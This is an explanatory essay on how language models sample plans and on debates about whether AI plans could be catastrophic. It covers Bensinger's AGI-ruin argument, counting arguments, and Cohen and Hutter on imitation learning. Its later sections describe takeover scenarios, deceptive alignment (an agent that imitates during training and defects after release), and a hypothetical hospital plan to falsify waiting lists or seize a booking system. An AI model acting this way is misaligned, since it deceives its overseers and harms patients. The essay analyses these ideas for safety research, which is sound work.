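# Plans Sampled from Generative Models and Their Likeness to Human Planning

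## Plans, predictive models and sampling

A large language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text, based on patterns in an enormous body of earlier text, most of which people wrote. When a user asks for a plan (a sequence of actions meant to bring about a stated result, such as a wedding for eighty guests or a shorter hospital waiting list), the model will produce one. Because the model learned from human writing, its plans tend to resemble human plans, and some AI safety researchers have hoped that this makes them safer to act on than plans from other kinds of machine. Critics answer that a model can represent people in great detail even if the process that produces its output is quite unlike a person. Judging who is right is hard without knowing what the model computes and what "a plan from the model" refers to.

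### How a model writes a plan

Language models work on tokens, which are fragments of text usually longer than a letter and shorter than a word. Krishnamurthy (2026), in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, puts a typical vocabulary at 50,000 to 100,000 tokens. Given the text so far, the network computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by raising the number *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. In Krishnamurthy's example, the vocabulary has only three words, and the scores after "The dog chased" are 2.0 for *cat*, 1.0 for *ball* and 0.1 for *car*. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11, which give probabilities of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10.

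The scores come from training. At each position in the training text, an algorithm computes a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. It then adjusts the network's weights, which are its internal numbers, to reduce the penalty. Over many similar passages, the penalty is lowest when the probabilities match the frequencies in the data. If 70 in 100 texts with the same opening continue with *hire*, the best probability to give *hire* is 0.70. Real models only approximate these frequencies, but this is why their output looks like the text they learned from.

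To write something new, the program draws one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. Drawing a token this way is called sampling. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, describes the procedure as a loop that adds one token at a time. The loop usually stops when the program draws a special token that marks the end. A few hundred rounds are enough for a plan.

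The probability of the finished text follows from the chain rule of probability, which *Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models* (2026) states for a text of *m* tokens:

P(t₁, …, tₘ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₘ | t₁, …, tₘ₋₁)

Any particular wording of a plan is extremely improbable. Two hundred tokens with a probability of one half each have a joint probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹. The relevant quantity for planning is the total probability of all the wordings that describe the same actions, since "hire forty nurses" and "recruit 40 nursing staff" are the same plan.

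The rule also shows that an early draw can strongly affect the rest of the text, since every later token depends on the ones before it, including the unlikely ones. Krishnamurthy makes this point about false statements: after one odd but coherent token, the network has no strong tendency to return to the facts, and the text can drift far from them while each step stays fluent. The same should hold for plans. If a plan happens to open with "First, obtain the administrator's password", the most likely continuations use the password.

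### Plan distributions and the hospital case

A plan distribution gives the probability that a source assigns to each possible plan for a task. The source can be a person, a population or a model. The phrase "a sampled plan" is ambiguous unless the speaker names the source, and people who argue about sampled plans can easily have different sources in mind.

One way to pick a plan at random is to draw from all possible texts. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴⁰ different texts of 200 tokens. Nearly all are gibberish, so a draw that gave each the same chance would almost never yield a plan. Writers who warn about random plans mean a draw from a narrower set, such as the plans that would succeed, and why those plans might be dangerous is a separate argument.

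The plans that humans write are a far smaller set than all possible plans, and some are much more likely than others. How likely each plan is depends on which humans are meant. For example, hospital managers and thriller writers both write plans for getting into a booking system, but for different reasons and at different rates.

The plans a model predicts form another distribution. It reflects the model's estimate of what text would follow a particular prompt, and the training text includes board minutes, satire and crime fiction. This distribution will be close to that of hospital managers' plans if the estimate is good and the prompt makes clear that a hospital manager is writing, but both conditions are quite uncertain.

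An example with invented numbers helps to distinguish the distributions. The task is to halve a hospital's waiting list in a year, and people given it propose one of four plans.

| Plan | Probability that a human proposes it | Chance of meeting the target as measured |
|---|---|---|
| A: hire staff | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| B: redesign scheduling | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| C: falsify the list | 0.049 | 0.90 |
| D: block new referrals by seizing the booking system | 0.001 | 0.99 |

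The words "as measured" matter a great deal because the target is a count of names on a list. Plan C deletes names without treating anybody, and plan D prevents new names from being added by taking over a system that the planner has no right to control. Both do far better on the count than A or B but leave sick people without care.

The values in the right-hand column depend only on the plans, while those in the middle column depend on who or what proposes them. If all four plans are equally likely, D turns up one time in four, but people propose it only one time in a thousand. A model that had learned the human probabilities perfectly would also return D once in a thousand draws, unless someone filtered its plans by whether they hit the target, which would change the odds a great deal.

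### Temperature and conditioning

A user can change a model's plan distribution without retraining it. The simplest control is temperature, written τ, a number by which the program divides every score before it applies softmax:

p(i) = exp(zᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / τ)

Here zᵢ is the score of token *i*. At τ = 1 the program samples from the model's learned probabilities. At τ = 0.5 the probability of *cat* after "The dog chased" rises from 0.66 to 0.86. At τ = 2 it falls to 0.50, while *car* roughly doubles to 0.19. (Krishnamurthy gives 0.90 and 0.46 for *cat*, which do not follow from the scores in the example.) As τ approaches zero the program always takes the top-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding.

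Temperature matters most for rare plans. Applying τ = 2 to the hospital plans as wholes means taking the square root of each human probability and rescaling the results so that they add up to one. Plan A then drops from 0.70 to 0.53, C rises from 0.049 to 0.14, and D rises twentyfold, from 0.001 to 0.02. At τ = 0.5, D shrinks to about two in a million. Actual systems apply temperature token by token, so their figures would differ, though a high temperature should generally still shift probability toward rare plans. A claim that a model "plans like a human" is therefore incomplete without the temperature.

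Conditioning is the more powerful control. It means fixing some facts, usually in the prompt, and sampling from what the model makes likely given those facts. The prompt is simply the start of the text and, as Krishnamurthy remarks, has no special status once generation starts. If the prompt mentions a hiring freeze, a good model of hospital managers will give plan A less probability and plan B more.

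*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) compares a language model to a system that predicts what a camera will show. The "camera" is the whole procedure by which text about the world ends up in the training data. On this reading, prompting a model means asking what else one would find in a world where that text had turned up. The inference can also be about the past. If somebody finds buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the treasure was very probably there yesterday. What the model infers depends on what it already represents. In the paper's example, the prompt reveals that Hubinger has left the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might infer that he went home to his family. A model with more information would represent that he grew up in the Bay Area, and might infer an earthquake.

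However, a user can condition only on observations. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, a user conditions on a camera showing a diamond in a vault, but the diamond may still be gone. For the hospital, a prompt might read "The following plan halved the list, and nobody cheated." This conditions only on that sentence appearing, and people who cheat also write such sentences.

All this assumes that the model works as a predictor of the world. Hubinger and colleagues argue that large language models plausibly do, but say they are less sure about models that have been further trained with human feedback, as is now normal.

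### Base models and post-trained models

Developers build a language model in stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a first stage called pre-training, in which the model learns from massive amounts of data. A language model does this through the next-token prediction described above, and the result is a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant or an agent, which is a system that acts with limited human oversight. Post-training usually includes supervised fine-tuning, which is more training on selected examples, and reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The reward may come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests.

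Most systems in use in 2026 are post-trained, largely with reinforcement learning. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) calls it a dominant framework for this stage. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, progress until about 2023 came mainly from ever larger amounts of pre-training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* attributes GPT-5's lower training compute partly to OpenAI's decision to prioritize post-training because it brought better returns.

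Reinforcement learning directly changes the distribution from which plans are sampled. The model generates several responses to a prompt, a reward function scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that high-scoring responses become more probable. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Clay and colleagues conclude that, under this penalty, training mostly shifts probability among outputs the base model could already produce.

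They tested how far this goes by rewarding models for producing one exact film quotation. A model that initially had about a 3.5% chance of producing the quotation learned to do so after about 40 steps without progress. A smaller model that started at about 0.5% never learned, because it produced the quotation so rarely that it had nothing to learn from. When the reward gave partial credit for near misses, however, training could instil behaviour that the base model had practically no chance of producing. A base model's plan distribution therefore strongly influences what the model does after post-training, but does not determine it.

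In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) compared base models with their post-trained versions on records of psychological experiments with 208,021 participants. They measured how much probability each model gave to the responses that people had made. Post-trained models did worse in almost every direct comparison. The average gap was 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. These effects are small, and button presses in a laboratory are very different from plans for a hospital. But the gap has grown among the instruction-following models of the Qwen family, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

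Post-trained models also repeat themselves more. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, drew 16 answers to each prompt from successive versions of the open model Olmo 3 and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The finished reasoning version kept 38% of the base model's variety, and the finished instruction-following version kept 34%. Most of the loss in the reasoning version came at supervised fine-tuning, where all the examples came from two other models. Reinforcement learning seems to have mattered less, since versions that went straight to it from the base model kept 93%. Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers, so losing it was no drawback. Still, a base model and its post-trained version can give quite different spreads of plans for the same prompt, and evidence about one does not necessarily apply to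 the other.

### Three questions about a sampled plan

Whether a plan looks human is a question about likeness of output, and one can study it by comparing a model's plans with people's. A single plan can look more or less human. Plan C looks human enough, since about one person in twenty would propose it.

The text of a plan is not enough to determine whether the process that produced it was like a human's. Hubinger and colleagues list many accounts of what might go on inside a language model, including a loose collection of rules of thumb, a simulator that picks from a repertoire of people, and a deceptive agent that seeks power. Several of these could produce the same paragraph about nurses.

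Whether the plan is safe to carry out depends on what would happen to the patients and the hospital if somebody acted on it.

Whether a plan looks human, whether it was produced the way people plan, and whether it is safe are separate questions. Suppose a scheduling program tries two million timetables and returns one that moves some clinics to Tuesday evenings. The plan looks human because it is a version of plan B that any manager might have drafted, though no human would have reached it by working through two million timetables. It is also safe, once the staff have checked that they can work those evenings. A tired manager with a deadline two weeks away might think the problem over as people do and still choose an unsafe plan, such as deleting four thousand names from the list.

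## Why a random successful plan might be dangerous

In the hospital example, plan D (seizing the booking system) is far likelier in an even draw from the four plans than in a draw from human proposals. Some AI safety researchers expect the plans of very capable AI systems to be closer to the even draw than to the human one, and they think this could be enough to kill everybody. Rob Bensinger's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) gives a compact version of the argument. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which is known for its pessimism about advanced AI, also hosts the post on its site. Many of the best objections come from readers' comments on the post.

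### The argument and its premises

The argument runs as follows.

1. Somebody draws a plan at random from all the plans that anyone could write down, weighted by length.
2. The only other thing known about the plan is that carrying it out would achieve something superhumanly hard. Bensinger's example is fast whole-brain emulation, which means running a working copy of a human brain as software.
3. The vast majority of plans that fit this description are lethal to humans.
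4. So pressing a button that carries out the plan would very probably kill everyone.
5. Machine learning is on course to produce things that are more like these random plans than like the plans of very clever humans.

Bensinger does not offer this as a proof. The philosopher David Chalmers later asked for a version with explicit premises and a conclusion. Bensinger responded with *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, where he wrote that people who expect disaster have usually been persuaded by many separate lines of evidence rather than a single deduction.

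"Weighted by length" presumably means that shorter plans are more likely, which is how readers took it. Some weighting of this kind is unavoidable because there are infinitely many possible texts, and their probabilities can't all be equal and still add up to one. A common rule gives a text of *n* binary digits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra digit halves the weight.

Bensinger has three reasons for thinking that most of the successful plans are lethal. One is that whole-brain emulation is so difficult that a plan which achieves it will usually involve acquiring enough knowledge and technology to do many other dangerous things.

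Bensinger also appeals to instrumental convergence, the claim that a few steps help with almost any goal. A plan to emulate a brain and a plan to cover Wales in tulips are both more likely to work if they begin by securing money, energy and computers and stopping anyone who might interfere. He treats this as a property of the plans themselves, so if he is right, such steps are common among successful plans no matter who or what wrote them.

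Finally, people are both resources and threats. A plan could use the matter in human bodies, and in the food, water and air that keep them alive, for something else. People could also build a rival AI. *But why would the AI kill us?*, another essay from the same debate, adds that killing people sounds much easier than monitoring them well enough to catch every attempt to build a rival.

A commenter under that essay disputed this last step. Even a moderately advanced civilisation, the commenter argued, could keep its chance of serious trouble from humanity below one in a billion for less than a trillionth of its resources. At that price, even a very slight preference for keeping people alive would decide the matter. This seems a good reply about an AI system that has preferences, but it says less about a random plan. A plan drawn by length and success spares people only if its steps happen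 to spare them, and extra steps for protecting people make a plan longer. (Steps for killing people do too.)

### Conditioning on success in the hospital

The hospital example shows how a harmful plan can come out on top even if nobody intends harm. Give each plan the same starting weight of 0.25 and then learn only that the plan meets the target as measured. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of each plan:

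P(plan | success) = P(plan) × P(success | plan) / P(success)

| Plan | Starting weight | Chance of meeting the target | Product | Probability given success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: hire staff | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.0125 | 2% |
| B: redesign scheduling | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.0500 | 9% |
| C: falsify the list | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.2250 | 42% |
| D: seize the booking system | 0.25 | 0.99 | 0.2475 | 46% |

The products add up to 0.535, which is P(success). Conditioning on success raises the combined share of C and D from 50% to 88%, because they succeed more often.

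A harder target makes the effect stronger. If the hospital had to halve its list in a week, hiring and rescheduling would almost certainly fail, and C and D would account for nearly all of the probability. This is why Bensinger's premise specifies a superhumanly hard goal. Ordinary human plans rarely end in catastrophe, but this does not reassure him. He thinks people trust such plans because the plans are weak, or because human brains came up with them.

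C and D meet the measure of success without achieving the goal, so a better measure would rule them out. That would not help in Bensinger's case, where the random plan does produce the brain emulation and the deaths are a side effect of how it does so.

The result also depends heavily on the starting weights. In this hospital, D is about five times as likely as B to meet the target, whatever the starting weights. If the two plans start with equal weights, D ends up about five times as probable as B. But people propose B 250 times as often as D, and if the starting weights reflect that, D ends up only about one fiftieth as probable as B. Much of the argument over Bensinger's post is about which starting weights to use.

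### Whether short successful plans are lethal

One commenter on Bensinger's post saw no reason for lethal plans to dominate if the draw favours simple plans and success is the only condition. A complete plan for taking over the world might easily be more complicated than a harmless plan for emulating a brain.

Under the 2⁻ⁿ rule, small differences in length produce large differences in weight. Suppose D takes ten more binary digits to write down than B, where one letter of ordinary computer text takes eight. D then starts with 1/1,024 of B's weight. Even after accounting for D's fivefold advantage in success, B is still about 200 times as probable as D.

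The commenter anticipated the defence that a takeover plan has many successful variants, because its other details hardly matter once it has taken control of everything. But these variants don't add to the plan's total weight. Ten binary digits of irrelevant detail produce 1,024 variants, each with 1/1,024 of the original weight. The total depends on how many digits have to be right. Takeover plans may have fewer such digits, since a plan that tolerates mistakes needs fewer exact instructions, but nobody knows how many either takeover or whole-brain emulation requires. Bensinger's "very high probability" therefore rests on a judgement about plans that no one has written.

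The same commenter suspected an unstated assumption that the AI would choose the plan most likely to succeed. A program could instead go through plans one at a time and stop at the first that seems good enough. The commenter argued that the danger then depends on the program's inductive biases, and one has to find out what those are.

In the hospital example, suppose a plan is "good enough" if it has at least a 15% chance of meeting the target, as B, C and D all do. A program that tries the plans in random order returns each of those three a third of the time. If it draws plans as often as people propose them, it returns B in 83% of runs, C in 16% and D in about three runs in a thousand. If the standard rises to 50%, B no longer qualifies and only the harmful plans are left. So stopping early gives some protection if decent plans can meet the standard, but they might not when the goal is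 superhumanly hard.

### When the plan is to build an AI

Another commenter agreed that a random short plan for a superhuman goal would probably be disastrous, but found the argument close to circular. The commenter thought the shortest such plan would be to run some obscure computer program, which would turn out to be an extremely capable AI, and do whatever it outputs. Random plans would then be dangerous because they build dangerous AI, but the argument was meant to explain why AI is dangerous. The commenter also doubted that thinking about such strange sets of programs gives good intuitions about how AI will go in practice.

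Bensinger replied that this adds a step to the argument without making it circular. If most random short plans that succeed at hard tasks kill everyone, he argued, that is the central problem, and whether they do it directly or by building an AI that builds another AI is a detail. He is right that an extra step doesn't make the argument circular, but a plan whose only step is to build a powerful AI won't persuade somebody who doubts that such an AI would be dangerous. To persuade them, Bensinger needs his three reasons to hold for whatever that AI does next, which depends on how the AI chooses its plans.

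He also explained that he prefers to talk about sequences of actions rather than programs because people tend to imagine a dangerous program as something like a lion, which is harmless in its cage. They conclude that an AI that can only recommend plans must be safe. But if the danger lies in the actions, a person who carries them out brings about the same result. An IT manager who works through plan D line by line will block the new referrals just as effectively as a program would.

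People can refuse to carry out a plan, and one commenter thought Bensinger's imagined button removed this protection. People have carried out many plans without killing everyone, and the builders of the first atomic bomb checked beforehand that it would not ignite the atmosphere. The commenter expected that research by humans and slightly superhuman AIs, with the usual reviews, would not be much more dangerous than human science.

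Human review would stop plan D as the table describes it, since any competent manager would recognise what it does. Review is much less useful when the reviewers cannot follow the plan. A plan for emulating a brain might rely on chemistry that no reviewer had ever seen, and the harmful step might look like all the others. Review therefore protects less the further a plan goes beyond what its reviewers understand, and Bensinger's argument concerns plans that go very far beyond it.

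### Whether training resembles a random draw

Even if the argument about random plans is sound, it matters only if AI systems produce such plans. Bensinger expects machine learning to yield things more like random plans than like the plans of a civilisation of people like the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann, because he thinks developers are building powerful general search processes rather than human-like minds in software. Humans resemble one another in values and thinking style because of complicated machinery in the brain that AI systems lack. He thinks the same problem would arise for a system trained to imitate people if it became capable enough. In a footnote, he concedes that neither comparison is a particularly good approximation of real machine learning systems.

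Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, disputed this claim in a Twitter reply to an earlier draft, and Bensinger copied the reply into the comments. Pope said that stochastic gradient descent, a standard method for adjusting a network's weights in training, is nothing like picking at random from all the weight settings that give a low penalty. He cited a paper on how the method favours regions where good settings cluster.

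Pope also argued against Bensinger that human plans do not look like random plans, which is evidence against the idea that layers of search tend to produce random-looking ones. He added that modern machine learning has converged on principles much like the brain's, with most of the learning coming from prediction and some reinforcement learning on top. In Pope's view, Bensinger had assumed a pessimistic starting distribution without arguing for it.

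Several commenters thought Pope had misread the word "random". Bensinger's wording already included a weighting by length, and a random draw can favour simple things. One commenter wrote that even if the cited paper was correct, it showed only that training samples with a different bias from the one people had assumed. Another pointed to research suggesting that gradient descent has much the same bias as the crude procedure of resetting a network to random weights until it happens to perform well. On that evidence, Pope's claim about training may have been too strong.

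None of this shows that a trained network's plans resemble random plans, because a network's weights are different from the text of a plan. One commenter noted that preferring short plans is quite different from preferring simple models of the world that then generate plans. For example, the simplest network that predicts hospital managers well could, for that reason, propose hiring nurses.

One commenter conceded that human behavior is some evidence against expecting a superintelligent AI to be ambitious and power-seeking. If people had reliably had those traits, the case for expecting them in an AI would have been stronger, so the fact that they do not must weaken it, though perhaps not by much. Another commenter thought Bensinger meant "random" only in comparison with human plans. People naturally do not look random to other people, so this tells us little about how an AI's plans would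 look to them.

Pope answered that any training process, including human learning, can be described as a random draw with some bias, so the description does not support a prediction of disaster. Anyone predicting disaster, he said, would have to say what the bias is and how it differs from the human one. A commenter called dxu asked why it was not enough that the biases differ at all. Pope replied that biases differ between people too. For example, patients whose brain hemispheres have been surgically separated have markedly unusual brains, but they do not all acquire alien values. He added that training on human data gives networks at least somewhat human-like biases.

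The exchange led one commenter to propose a better version of Bensinger's argument. Human biology and culture give the distribution of human plans many peculiar features. Large neural networks lack these features, so their distribution of plans will differ from any person's much more than two people's differ from each other. Given instrumental convergence, that is a reason to expect disaster. The commenter saw some hope in the huge amount of human text that models learn from, but thought the burden of proof was on the optimists.

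This version is clearer because it replaces "random" with a claim about how far apart two distributions are, which researchers can at least partly test. But a large difference is not dangerous by itself. A model that proposed redesigning the schedule 70% of the time and hiring staff 25% of the time would be very unlike the people in the hospital example, and patients would be better off. The danger depends on how much probability the model gives to plans like D and how strongly anything then selects for success. Another commenter observed that a user can ask a predictive model what a human would do, which draws on a different set of plans than the set of all plans that would work. Pope guessed that a full review would slightly or moderately favor the view that brains and networks converge, with unclear consequences for safety.

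### Plans, planners and counting arguments

In *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*, Alex Turner argues that predicting that an AI will choose a dangerous plan requires some assumption about its "psychology", which roughly means how it tends to generate and choose plans. He therefore rejects the idea that the danger lies in the plans themselves, though he does not claim that advanced AI is safe. He imagines standing in a hallway from which he can enter a room with an apple or a room with a banana. The building prevents him from eating both within a minute, whatever he thinks or wants, but it does not determine which room he enters. Similarly, Turner argues, reality fixes which plans are available and what each one requires, but those facts alone are not enough to predict which plan an AI will choose.

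Bayes' rule helps show what each side has right. Plan D works five times as often as plan B in this hospital, whoever is planning, and Bensinger's instrumental convergence is a claim about facts of this kind. The starting weights, however, depend on the planner, and so does what it does with its estimates of success. It might, for example, reject plan D and keep looking. Bensinger's first four premises stipulate the starting weights. That is legitimate in a thought experiment, but it means that extending the argument to real AI systems depends on his comparison with machine learning.

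A commenter replied that Turner gave the thought experiment too little credit, because counting possibilities often does explain what happens. The air in a room spreads out because nearly all arrangements of its particles are spread out, even though somebody could force them to one side. The commenter argued that if most programs that lead to mind uploading also kill humanity, that is an interesting first reason for worry, and it remains one even if an AI could in principle favour the safe programs. The commenter accepted that AI might turn out not to be like the air at all.

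Nora Belrose and Pope criticised this style of reasoning in 2024, under the name of counting arguments. To make a counting argument is to infer that an outcome is likely because it occurs in a large share of the possibilities. They objected to using such arguments to predict what gradient descent will produce. In the 2026 essay *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges commends their piece and extends the criticism to MIRI's position as a whole.

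Gyges compares MIRI's reasoning to a creationist argument. Creationists count the possible proteins, observe that almost none of them work, and conclude that evolution could never have found the ones that do. But evolution modifies proteins that already work rather than picking at random from the whole set, and working proteins tend to resemble each other. The human proteins for seeing red and green, for instance, are about 96% similar. Gyges argues that AI developers also start from what they have, earlier models and enormous amounts of human data, so the size of the space of possible minds is very little help in predicting what the next model will be like.

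This is a strong objection to anyone who infers doom from the number of possible minds, and Gyges quotes MIRI's writers coming close to that inference. It is less effective against the first part of Bensinger's argument, where he assumes that a plan succeeds and asks what else successful plans have in common. The evolution analogy does not settle that question either, because natural selection preserves whatever reproduces, including many parasites. Gyges does weaken the comparison with machine learning, because a developer who modifies an existing model a little at a time is not drawing from all the plans that could be written.

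Gyges accepts that an incautious developer could still cause a disaster, but thinks the developer would have to badly misjudge how large a step they had taken, or how well anyone understood the existing systems. Bensinger expects some very large steps. The same post opens by claiming that AI able to do science as humans do will probably far outperform them immediately or very soon afterwards.

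## Can a predicted human plan replace a human-made one?

A commenter under *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* proposed a way around the danger of random plans. A user would ask a predictive model how a human would do X and then follow the answer, instead of telling the model to do X. Since this draws on a different set of plans, the commenter thought Bensinger needed a separate argument for why predicted human plans would be dangerous.

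In the hospital example, a perfect predictor would nearly always return plan A (hire staff) or B (redesign scheduling), and hardly ever plan D (seize the booking system). But the plans are weak. Averaged over everything people propose, the chance of meeting the target is only 13%. Because a model can write a plan in seconds and the user can draw as many as they like, accepting weak plans would be worthwhile if a predicted plan were as safe as a human one. The claim that it is as safe requires three premises.

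1. The plan the model returns is close to what a human would have written.
2. That human would have written a safe plan.
3. The plan stays safe when somebody other than its author carries it out.

Any of these can fail while the others hold. For example, a model might match a dishonest manager's plans perfectly. A sound plan might also go wrong because the person following it doesn't know why the clinics had to be on Tuesdays.

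### The argument that no human has killed everyone

*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025, *AI Magazine*) makes the most developed case for the first two premises. Imitation learning means training a system to do what a human would do in the same situation. Training a model to predict the next word of human text is an example, since the model learns to write what a person would have written next.

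Cohen and Hutter point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and they think very few humans who did would accept human extinction. An AI system that took control and let everyone die would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of a human and easy to tell apart from one, whereas an advanced imitator would probably imitate well. Because training pushes the system towards being indistinguishable from humans, they argue, anyone who predicts extinction should have to justify every step of the scenario.

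The argument is narrower than its title might suggest, because it concerns only extinction and only systems trained purely to imitate. It doesn't rule out lesser harms. People sometimes falsify waiting lists, so an excellent imitator could return plan C. Cohen and Hutter think that reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term are a serious danger, and they want regulators to treat these agents differently from imitators. Most language models in use have had both kinds of training. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that the usual penalty for straying from the base model is an unreliable safeguard.

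A model can also be very close to human by ordinary measures and still be too likely to propose a rare, terrible plan. Suppose a model proposes D in 2% of draws instead of 0.1%, proposes A slightly less often, and otherwise matches people exactly. It would be twenty times as likely as a person to propose seizing the booking system, but its average training penalty would be only about 2% higher than that of a perfect predictor. Somebody who read fifty of its plans would expect to see D once.

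More training data would reduce an error like this, and Cohen and Hutter are surely right that a good predictor would give very little probability to a human taking over the world. But if people follow millions of plans, the size of that small probability matters a great deal, and we can learn almost nothing about it from the predictor's accuracy on common plans.

### Krueger's argument about simpler planners

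In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, David Krueger (2019) argued that imitation itself could produce a dangerous planner. He reasoned that a flexible model that favours simple explanations and learns to imitate human decisions should end up with a good approximation of the process behind those decisions, which includes planning. He expected imitation to be especially likely to produce mesa-optimisation, where a trained system contains an optimising process of its own.

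The user wants a planner that works as humans do, but an imitator might learn superhuman planning instead. Krueger raised this concern in the comments on *Just Imitate Humans?*, a forum post that proposed making AI safe by having it imitate people. "Achieve X as well as possible" is presumably simpler to describe than "achieve X as a human would, with all the human's habits and blind spots", so an imitator that favours simplicity might learn the simpler description.

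The post's author replied that the evidence would immediately rule out this possibility, because a planner of the kind Krueger feared would take over the world in pursuit of almost any goal, and the people in the training data do not behave that way.

The arithmetic strongly supports this reply. Suppose an ideal planner takes 100 fewer binary digits to describe than a human one. Each extra digit halves a description's weight, so the ideal planner's description starts with 2¹⁰⁰ times the weight of the human one. Suppose also that the human description gives each observed action twice the probability that the ideal one does. The two descriptions then have equal weight after 100 observations, and after 200, which is far fewer than a language model learns from, the human description has 2¹⁰⁰ times the weight of the ideal one.

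Krueger called the reply a very good argument but was still deciding how decisive it was. He still had doubts about neural networks, which do not weigh every hypothesis as an ideal statistician would. He imagined a network that learns in bursts, first discovering planning in general and only later adding human limits and shortcuts. In between, there could be a dangerous period when it plans, but not yet like a human. This would matter if somebody used the model then or if training ended too early. Developers usually finish training before release, which helps, but they have no sign that the network has learned all the human limits.

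Cohen and Hutter consider a more careful version of the argument, in which people happen to have acted optimally in a few situations. The simplest explanation of those cases might be that the person acted optimally, so the imitator would do the same in similar situations. They object that the imitator has to account for the whole dataset, and the rule "act like a human, except in situations A, B and C, where you should act optimally" is oddly cumbersome. Nobody could collect a dataset of only optimal actions either, because people cannot reliably recognise them. And if acting optimally means taking over the world as a precaution, no human has ever acted optimally.

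They also consider that an imitator might learn the wrong explanation because it is only a small change away from the right one. They reply that a capable learning algorithm would make that change, since training rewards explanations for how well they fit the data.

This answers the worry about tasks that people do, but it is a weaker answer for tasks that nobody has done. A system that imitated humans on every familiar task and planned ideally on unfamiliar ones would fit the data just as well as a system that imitated humans throughout. More data about familiar tasks can't distinguish the two, so which one training produces depends on the learning method's inductive bias. Cohen and Hutter argue reasonably that the mixed system is more complicated, but researchers don't know the inductive biases of large networks well enough to be sure that training would favor the simpler one.

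### Whether part of the imitator could take control

Three other arguments that Cohen and Hutter answer involve some part of the imitator pursuing its own ends. (They also reply to Paul Christiano's argument that intelligent beings might manipulate a predictor from within its own hypotheses.)

The attention director argument comes from a 2008 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI. Very good prediction sometimes requires deciding what to attend to and which thoughts to pursue, and those decisions serve the goal of predicting accurately. Most goals are easier to achieve with complete control over humanity and its resources, so the part of the system that directs attention would try to gain that control.

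Cohen and Hutter first note that predicting one human action is a very short-term goal, while the case for seizing control is strongest for long-term ones. Their main reply is about how the attention director would model the effects of its actions, which it must do to choose among them. In a simple model, its choices affect only the current computation, which ends when the prediction comes out. In a more complicated model, its choices also affect a physical computer on Earth and, through it, the rest of the world.

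Both models fit everything that has happened so far, because engineers build computers so that a running calculation does not disturb its surroundings. Cohen and Hutter therefore expect the simpler model to be favored. An attention director with that model would have no reason to look for ways to affect the outside world.

A critic could reply that a good predictor of humans already represents Earth in detail, including the computer on which the predictor runs, so the complicated model would add almost no complexity. Cohen and Hutter answer that a description of Earth covers only the choices the attention director actually makes. To compare options, the attention director must also represent what would follow from choices it does not make. The physics of the described world does not determine how to connect those possible choices to physical events, so specifying the connection adds complexity.

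This is convincing as long as training rewards the system only for its current prediction. Hubinger and colleagues similarly assume a myopic predictor, which chooses each output because it is the best prediction available and never to make later predictions easier. They do not expect a purely predictive model to turn the world into a supercomputer to improve its forecasts, unless it is predicting an agent that would. However, training that rewards results over a long series of actions, as reinforcement learning often does, gives a system an incentive to choose outputs for their later effects.

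Yudkowsky also made the rational subroutine argument in 2023. According to this argument, if a system can simulate a human working out how to achieve something, the system contains the ability to do such reasoning. That reasoning might lead to the conclusion that controlling humans is the best way to achieve its ends.

Cohen and Hutter reply that the reasoning inside an imitator only has to be as good as a human's, which is decent but a bit lazy and never uses all available resources. They also distinguish working out a plan from carrying it out. Suppose the routine's task is to get computers manufactured by sending emails and using a bank account. It might compute exactly which keys to press, but its output is only a set of values in a computer's memory, so no computers get made unless something sends the emails and spends the money.

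This seems right as a reply to the fear that a routine will escape from the imitator. But it does little to protect a user who intends to follow the plan, since the user will then send the emails and spend the money. The user's protection is that the routine used human methods to serve a human's goal, which the first two premises were supposed to establish.

The last of the three is deceptive alignment, which Cohen and Hutter adapt from *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Hubinger and others. In this scenario, a network contains an agent with a goal of its own. During training, the agent imitates humans so that the training algorithm does not change its goal. After release, it stops imitating them and pursues the goal.

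They note that the 2019 paper's examples all involve reinforcement learning, so extending its argument to imitation needs separate support. They also doubt that the agent would have the beliefs this account requires. Training selects for accurate predictions of human behaviour, and an agent can make those without representing itself as a lasting thing that will survive the next weight update.

Their other reply is that the agent could not protect itself. To keep imitating, the network needs a part that computes what a human would do. During training, the agent's only useful job is to approve that part's output every time. A rock could do that equally well, they write, so the training algorithm should gradually replace the agent with something that always approves, or use its weights for something more useful. This would happen whatever the agent did, since it can only approve the imitation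 or spoil it, and spoiling it would prompt the training algorithm to correct it.

Cohen and Hutter admit that this argument is not conclusive, because it depends on the design of the network. The agent and the part that imitates humans might share weights. Even then, they expect the agent to fade, much as a network that identifies artists from audio and subjects from images would lose its skill with audio if it were then trained only on images.

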